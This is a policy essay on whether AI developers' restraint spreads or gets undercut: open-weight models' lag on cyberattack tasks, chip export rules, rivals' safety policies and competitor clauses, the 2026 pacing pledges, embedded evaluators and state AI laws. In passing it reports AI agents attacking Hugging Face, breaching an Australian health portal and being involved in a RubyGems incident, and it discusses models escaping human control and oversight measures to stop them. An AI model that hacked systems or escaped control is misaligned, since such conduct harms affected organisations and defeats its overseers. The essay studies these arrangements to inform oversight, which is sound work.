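Vetting by two American companies keeps an ability from criminals only until somebody publishes a comparable model that anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure came from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. In simulated attacks, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

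Open-weight models are also cheaper. A full attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did worse than the other two, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, came closer to the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it jointly with AISI before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. So a little over three months after Mythos Preview, a model whose developer planned to publish its weights could sometimes complete an attack that no model had completed before April.

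But it was much less reliable than the leading models. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 known flaws, it never produced the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

In November, another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, ranked first among open-weight models in Epoch AI's ranking of cyber ability. It matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That lag is close to Epoch's January 2026 estimate for AI in general, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

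Judging danger from a lag in months requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader can, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months leaves a larger gap in ability, but the follower also reaches any given level of danger sooner.

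If the six-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview by October or early November 2026, counting from Mythos Preview's announcement. This estimate is rough, because AISI warned that the lag could not predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Chip controls

The US government can try to lengthen the lag by limiting the chips that Chinese developers use. It has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese labs could rent the same chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

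Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A slower release schedule lengthens the lag even if each model is as good as before. Suppose every Moonshot model is six months behind the frontier on the day it appears. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows to 12 months just before the next release and averages nine. If it releases one a year, the lag grows to 18 months and averages 12. Fewer chips would probably also make each model worse. But another Chinese developer may release a model in between, in which case the lag of the best available open-weight model would grow by less than Moonshot's.

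Chinese chips offer a partial way round the rule. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But serving customers takes less computing power than training a frontier model, and the chips are in short supply. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Smuggling is another way round the rule. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed it was happening, PBS News reported.

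The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Even if it works, it can't recall models people have already downloaded. It also doesn't stop American rivals from supplying what one developer withholds, so it would not have delayed GPT-5.5.

### What sets the speed of replacement

| Withheld | First comparable substitute | Delay | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (February 2019) | A copy by two graduates | 6 months | Outside research and a detector |
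| DALL-E 2 (April 2022) | Stable Diffusion | 4½ months | Gradual admission of users |
| Voice Engine (March 2024) | ElevenLabs, already on sale | None | Not applicable |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-5.5, also with restrictions | 23 days | Partners began searching for flaws |

The number of capable rivals matters because the withheld product comes back as soon as the fastest of them is ready. Suppose that each rival has a constant chance of finishing in any month, would take *M* months on average, and works independently of the others. With *n* rivals, the average wait for the first is *M*/*n*. If that rival then supplies everyone, the expected replacement rate over *T* months is:

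***s* = 1 − (1 − e^(−*x*))/*x*, where *x* = *nT*/*M***

If each rival needs 18 months on average, the replacement rate over the first year is 0.27 with one rival, 0.57 with three and 0.75 with six. Real labs are not independent, because they read the same research, buy the same chips and hire one another's staff. They therefore tend to reach similar capabilities at about the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in April 2026. More importantly, *n* should include only rivals that are willing to supply what the first developer withheld. OpenAI was able to replace Mythos Preview for criminals but chose not to, so the first rivals to count in that case are the open-weight developers.

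The cost of copying a model determines who can become a rival. Two graduates with donated computing power could copy GPT-2. Very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, is a cheaper way to catch up. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. A limited release makes distillation harder because rivals without access to the model can't collect its outputs. Selling Fable 5 to the public gave up some of that protection, so Anthropic added a classifier to detect distillation.

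An announcement can also speed up rivals by showing them that an approach works. OpenAI's description of GPT-2 clearly helped the two graduates. The other cases are harder to blame on announcements. The researchers behind Stable Diffusion had published their basic method in December 2021, four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and GPT-5.5 appeared too soon to be a response to Mythos Preview. But defenders can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of. With OpenAI so close behind, Anthropic would probably have gained little by keeping Mythos Preview secret, and software companies would have lost their warning.

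### A measurement from cigarette sales

None of these cases has a comparison group, so nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had not held back. A case from retail is a better test. On 3 September 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in all its shops, giving up an estimated $2 billion in annual sales. No law required this, and its main competitors, Walgreens and Rite Aid, kept selling cigarettes.

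After CVS stopped selling cigarettes, its research institute compared cigarette purchases in 13 states where the chain had at least 15% of the pharmacy market with those in states where it had no shops. It counted purchases at supermarkets, convenience stores and petrol stations as well as pharmacies, so a smoker who switched shops would not show up as a reduction. Over the first eight months, purchases fell by about 1% more in the 13 states, the institute reported in 2015.

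The replacement rate also depends on how many cigarettes CVS used to sell. If it had 4% of all cigarette sales in those states, a 1% fall means that other shops replaced three-quarters of its sales, so *s* was 0.75. If its share was only 2%, *s* was 0.5. In both cases replacement was incomplete, even though nearby shops often sold identical cigarettes and no competitor had to develop a new product.

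In *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing* (2017), Jennifer Polinski and colleagues found that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying them than households that had bought theirs elsewhere. Among households that had bought at least three packs a month, the CVS-only ones were more than twice as likely to stop. This suggests that the small inconvenience of going to another store was enough to make some people stop buying cigarettes.

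The comparison wasn't randomized, so states without CVS shops may differ from the others in their taxes, their smoking habits or how fast smoking was already declining. A 1% difference is small enough to come from one of these. Household records can also miss packs that people bought with cash and never reported. Several of the researchers worked for CVS, which had an interest in the result. CVS also announced that smokers in the 13 states had bought 95 million fewer packs. Its decision alone can't explain that drop, because Americans were buying about 13 billion packs a year, and 95 million is more than 1% of eight months' sales in the entire country.

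How far the result applies to AI depends on who the customers are. A smoker who used to buy cigarettes while picking up a prescription may not make another stop for them, much as most people who used Grok to undress strangers in photos had never sought out a nudify site. A criminal who expects to make millions from breaking into a bank will go to far more trouble to find a substitute.

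## When rivals copy one developer's restraint

OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview within weeks, and it too restricted access to its model. If Anthropic's example was part of the reason, then the term for rivals' reactions in the earlier formula, *i*, was positive. Imitation is hard to prove, because two companies may independently hold back for the same reason.

### How an example could spread

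One developer's restraint can make restraint easier for others. A company that publishes its safety tests saves others the work of inventing them, and shows that a company can use them and stay in business. Staff and customers can then ask other companies to do the same, and a company that refuses may look worse than its peers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), adds that a reputation for safety can attract business partners and give a company more influence over future regulation.

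Dario Amodei calls this process a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses recruitment to encourage it. Many people who accept a job at Anthropic say a particular responsible practice attracted them, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

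Amodei is well placed to see this happen, but he has an interest in believing it, and he doesn't name the practices or count the recruits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. Rivals might still copy the practice, but they could drop it once they found it didn't help them hire. Researchers could test the claim better by asking recruits for their reasons anonymously and comparing the answers with the dates on which rivals changed their practices.

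Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company has more influence over others, but its lead also makes the whole field move faster. The same company can add to *i* by setting an example and subtract from it by giving rivals someone to chase. Mowshowitz thinks the added influence isn't worth the added speed if Anthropic's own standards are too low. Amodei says a company that is behind can still set an example, though less effectively.

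### The spread of frontier safety policies

Frontier safety policies are the best-documented case of possible imitation. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish such a policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

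| Period | Organisations publishing their first policy | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September–December 2023 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| January 2024 to the Seoul summit | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Rest of 2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 |
| January–March 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia | 12 |
| April–October 2025 | Shanghai AI Lab | 13 |

Williams and colleagues also count 13 policies by October 2025. Twelve came from the 20 companies that had made the Seoul promise, at the summit or later. The other eight had not published one eight months after the deadline.

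Most of the policies have the same basic structure as Anthropic's, but they differ in what they cover. In October 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon all had a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research. Meta's policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its test for the most serious category was also demanding, because a model qualified only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model.

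In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded 12 AI companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The policies scored between 8% and 35%. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting all the best practices already in use among the 12. Companies had therefore copied the general form of a safety policy much more readily than its strictest parts.

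### Did companies copy Anthropic or answer governments?

Governments were asking for these policies while companies were writing them. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety practices. OpenAI said in its reply that it was working on a policy like the one it released that December. Google DeepMind published just before the Seoul summit, and seven of the 13 organisations published in the three months around the Paris deadline. Naver, from South Korea, and G42, from Abu Dhabi, published policies although neither competes much with Anthropic for staff. This suggests that governments had more influence than rivals on when companies published.

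The Seoul promise, with its thresholds, safeguards and commitment to halt, closely resembles the policy Anthropic had published eight months earlier. Anthropic's example probably influenced what governments asked for, and so reached companies that might never have copied a competitor directly. Some of the credit belongs to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, which had helped to develop the idea and was promoting it to other companies. Without Anthropic, a different developer might have gone first.

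Anthropic's example probably affected the content of these policies and perhaps brought them forward by some months, but most of the later adopters would probably have published something anyway. Newer policies can't help settle how much the example mattered, because California has required large frontier developers to publish one since January 2026.

### Publishing a policy and following it

Copying a promise reduces harm only if it changes what a company does. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined 16 companies that had made eight promises to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. The researchers turned each promise into a list of actions and looked for public evidence that the company had taken them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model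 weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company might protect its weights well but say little about it, to avoid helping thieves. Even so, rivals have little reason to believe a promise that outsiders can't check, and the race models suggest that rivals slow down only for promises they believe.

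Ratings of the companies' wider conduct show a similar gap. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, published grades that a panel of outside experts had given to eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Meta, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), DeepSeek and Alibaba, received a D or D−. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to keep control of highly advanced AI. The institute campaigns for regulation, so its choice of questions isn't neutral. Among the five low scorers, xAI and Meta had published safety policies and the other three had not, which suggests that having a policy made little difference to the panel's grades.

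Outsiders have also questioned how Anthropic follows its own policy. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the next report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

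The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary promises. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association later introduced Responsible Care, safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. The association did not send inspectors or punish members who ignored the codes. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used official records of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies could join for the reputation and leave the work to other members, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without penalties.

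Later evidence was more mixed. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study that year they estimated that it reduced accidents by about 69%. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the owner's plant and makes the news, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies behave the same way, voluntary promises will do more to prevent embarrassing failures than to reduce risks that fall on outsiders. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical companies, which should make each one easier to monitor.

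### How loosening spreads

A developer can also follow a rival in relaxing its standards, and several have written this possibility into their policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations compared their own risks with those of competitors' models. Some of these passages are competitor clauses, which let a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. As of October 2025, the six policies varied in how clearly they allowed this:

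- **Anthropic** might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.
- **OpenAI** could adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had released such a system. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer".
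- **Google DeepMind** wrote that some measures would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". It might also apply weaker security to a model that was no more capable than less secure public ones.
- **Meta** had its test of whether a catastrophe would happen without that particular model, which could exempt a model if a rival's was just as dangerous.
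- **Microsoft and Amazon** measured how much help a model gave beyond existing tools. Microsoft included open-weight models in that comparison, and Amazon's wording might cover rivals' models too.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. It broadened this exception in October 2024, before the other five companies introduced their versions between February and April 2025. This order is consistent with the others copying Anthropic, but four of the five passages appeared in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline, and growing competition could have pushed all the companies in the same direction. Loosening is not always permanent. Google DeepMind removed its most explicit sentence in September 2025, though it kept the passages described above.

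These clauses have a sensible rationale. Safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate customers, and one company's safeguards protect nobody if criminals can get the same help just as easily elsewhere (a replacement rate of 1).

Williams and colleagues argue that companies will often be wrong to assume that the criminals they refuse will get the same help from a careless rival. A criminal may not know that the careless model exists, may find it hard to use, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. Suppose that 100 people ask a careful company for help with a crime, it refuses them all, and 60 then get help from a careless rival. If the careful company drops its safeguards because its rival has none, all 100 get help. Sexual deepfakes, for example, multiplied when Grok, a popular product, began to supply what obscure websites already sold.

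The argument for the clauses is even weaker when the harm is accidental. A chatbot that encourages suicide does more damage the more people use it, whatever other chatbots do. Williams and colleagues also consider a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. Adding a second such model would raise the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%, if the two risks are independent.

A company also has to judge its rival's model correctly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not tell whether its own model had crossed a threshold. It would know much less about a competitor's model, and the competitor may keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to settle these doubts in its own favour.

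Even accurate judgements could lower standards across the industry, because if several companies have such clauses, the least careful developer can set the level for all of them. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival limits this, but a company could keep that promise by being only slightly better than the worst. Williams and colleagues also warn that following a rival may not be a legal defence. They compare it to the case of a worker who develops cancer after exposure at several asbestos mines. Some courts would hold every mine liable, even though avoiding the exposure at any one mine would not have prevented the illness.

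### The pledges of September 2026

The clearest recent test of whether restraint spreads began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow how fast they make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply that summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which he regarded as a warning to every lab. Under his proposal, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

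Amodei proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, who would have ongoing access to a company's systems, much as an employee does. The second was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Embedded evaluators would make later promises more credible, because they could tell rivals whether a company was keeping its word.

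Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) recorded the responses that day. Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later, xAI's Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that labs needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

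This is better evidence of imitation than the history of safety policies, because Altman promised the same specific measure and did so in response to Amodei. It is weaker evidence that Amodei changed anyone's mind about slowing down. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, members of Congress were demanding action before the midterm elections, and many employees of AI companies supported the petition for pacing. The day before the essay appeared, Altman had told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz also suggests that the companies may have wanted to avoid a harsher crackdown. The executives probably had similar reasons to act, and Amodei's essay gave them a specific measure to adopt.

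### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic was already doing part of what it promised. METR's staff had begun an assessment inside the company on 12 August, a month before the essay. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team had six people, with company equipment and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto the team's findings, but it could remove information in categories set in advance, and it decided which information fell into them.

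According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. If so, publishing it could have worked against pacing, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see.

Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic raise a different problem. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluations, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also have a partnership to help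 businesses use Claude. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. Accenture appears not to meet this condition, while METR took no payment for its assessment.

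In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also taken first steps towards voluntarily following five principles he wanted lawmakers to adopt. They cover risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on self-improving AI, and pacing. He hoped to formalise these steps over time, so rivals and governments could not yet hold Anthropic to them.

### What OpenAI and the others did

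OpenAI moved more slowly and gave outsiders less access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 22 September the company published principles for outside assessors, including time for it to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms for two of them differ from METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

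| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can remove information in set categories | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

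Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more and will report publicly what OpenAI refuses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. These rights make a restricted assessment more useful because readers can see what the evaluators could not check.

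METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent oversight (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. OpenAI said the programme met a different commitment, the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz considers that plausible but notes that the accord requires less than Altman had offered. A shared promise can bring in companies that would otherwise have done nothing, but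 it can also give a company that promised more an easier standard to meet.

In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way for evaluators to raise urgent concerns. Neither lab had fully met this standard. OpenAI's pilots are temporary, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027. Anthropic's arrangement had produced detailed reports within two months of the pledge, but they lacked important evidence.

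In their statements on 12 September, as Berkowitz quoted them, Musk and Hassabis named no evaluator and set no date. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon had all worked with METR on earlier trial risk assessments, so they had some experience to build on. But agreeing with an essay takes almost no effort, so a researcher measuring how far restraint has spread should count a company only when evaluators have access.

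### Has anyone slowed down?

In the evaluators' first published measurement, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

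This does not show that Anthropic broke its promise, because nearly all of the period came before the essay. If Anthropic had halved its pace on 12 September, the slowdown would have covered about an eighth of the period, because METR's team finished less than seven weeks later. The estimate would have fallen from 1.9 to about 1.8, a change far too small to detect with such a wide margin of error.

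New model releases don't show whether a company is pacing itself either. Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 since the essay, but Amodei had said that pacing would not stop technical progress. A company could keep releasing models while pacing itself, or it could call its ordinary testing schedule "pacing" and change nothing. On the night of the pledges, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the pledges were a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Without an agreed measure of pace, neither Sacks nor the companies can show who was right.

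Researchers would normally compare the companies that made the pledge with similar ones that did not. But the leaders of the main American labs all endorsed pacing on the same day, which leaves mostly Chinese developers for comparison. Those developers lost some access to advanced chips when the new American rule took effect in November, so they may slow down for reasons unrelated to the pledge.

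Records from inside each lab would be more useful. Evaluators could use them to check whether, after 12 September, a company changed how long it tested its models before staff began using them, or how much computing power it spent on safety research. They would need permission to publish the results, including those for models the company never sells. Transluce's current agreement with OpenAI does not allow that.

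## How voluntary restraint becomes law, or delays it

A law could let evaluators inspect and publish such records whether or not the lab agreed. Legislators who write such laws often start from what companies already do, which shows that a rule is feasible and gives them wording to borrow. A company that already bears the cost of a practice also has a reason to want its rivals to bear it. But legislators can also conclude from the same practice that they don't need a law.

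### From company policy to statute

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing it is optional, but it gives developers a recognised way to meet mandatory duties in the AI Act.

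| Rule | Earlier company practice | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy with risk thresholds | Anthropic from 2023, then others | Publish it and follow it | Much the same | Send it to the AI Office and follow it |
| Report on each new model | "System cards" from OpenAI and others | Publish one on release | Much the same | Send one to the AI Office |
| Reports of serious incidents | Occasional | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
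| Halt if the risk is too high | Anthropic's 2023 promise and the Seoul promise | No duty | In the legislature's bill, but not in the final law | Go ahead only if the developer judges the risk acceptable |

The laws match company practice most closely on safety policies. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and internal oversight, which companies' own policies already covered. Twelve organisations had published such a policy by March 2025, so opponents could hardly argue that writing one was impossible.

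SB 53 adds a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking the published policy. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Each developer still sets its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic ended its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not require it to keep that promise.

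The EU code comes closer to turning the original promise into a rule, although developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Legislators had less voluntary practice to draw on when writing rules for reporting incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes doubts about which incidents the act requires developers to report. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian health portal in June. The institute thinks the act's unclear wording may be part of the reason.

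Not all companies that already had safety policies wanted them made compulsory. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic also helped pass the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. OpenAI had published a safety policy in 2023, but it urged Newsom to let companies comply by following the EU code or a federal agreement instead. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53.

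OpenAI joined Anthropic in supporting the New York law after Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's. Those changes removed a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Copying California therefore spread a rule that companies could accept, but it replaced a stricter one that New York's legislature had already passed.

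### Federal pre-emption

Congress could still override, or pre-empt, these state laws. Many companies would rather follow one national rule than 50 different ones. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year block on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the White House (2026) also asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Congress had not passed such a law by the end of November 2026.

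The effect of pre-emption depends on what replaces the state laws. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would build on the state laws and require CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The law would therefore ensure evaluation before release only if CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

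Anthropic wants Congress to override state law only with federal rules that are at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the plan summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, states could still regulate matters such as child safety. In November Amodei went further, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He wrote that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules in most areas. A federal ceiling copied from SB 53 would prevent states from requiring more than the industry was already doing in 2025.

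### How voluntary action can forestall a law

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled the opposite process in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a paper about industrial pollution. In their model, citizens who want a law must pay to organise and lobby for it, but firms can first choose to clean up voluntarily. Firms can do less than the law would require, as long as they do enough that campaigning for it is no longer worth the cost.

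Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would bring the public $100 million in benefits and that a campaign for it would cost $30 million. If firms voluntarily provide $75 million of those benefits, the law would add only $25 million, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up with $75 million instead of the $70 million it would have had after paying for the campaign, and the firms also gain because they avoid a stricter rule.

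Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this theory with American data on toxic releases. Firms reduced their releases faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and where a campaign for stricter laws would therefore be easier. This supports the idea that firms restrain themselves when they fear a law, though customers in those states may also have cared more about pollution. The study doesn't show that the firms' restraint prevented any laws.

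The good result also depends on the public knowing what firms do. If the firms in the example appear to provide $75 million in benefits but provide only $20 million, the public gives up a law worth $70 million for much less. A firm can also abandon its voluntary practice after campaigners have moved on to other issues. Both problems are serious in AI, where outsiders can check little of what a lab does and Anthropic has already withdrawn its best-known promise.

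### The White House accord

Both processes could follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

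1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord lists no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). It also does not limit the speed of development, and in Gan's three-lab model, voluntary audits of this kind would not slow the race.

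The signatories accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense. A legislator who wanted to do so could use wording that six companies had already endorsed. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, which suggests that compliance would be feasible and fairly cheap for them. Such a law would still add to SB 53, which requires neither an outside audit nor a board committee.

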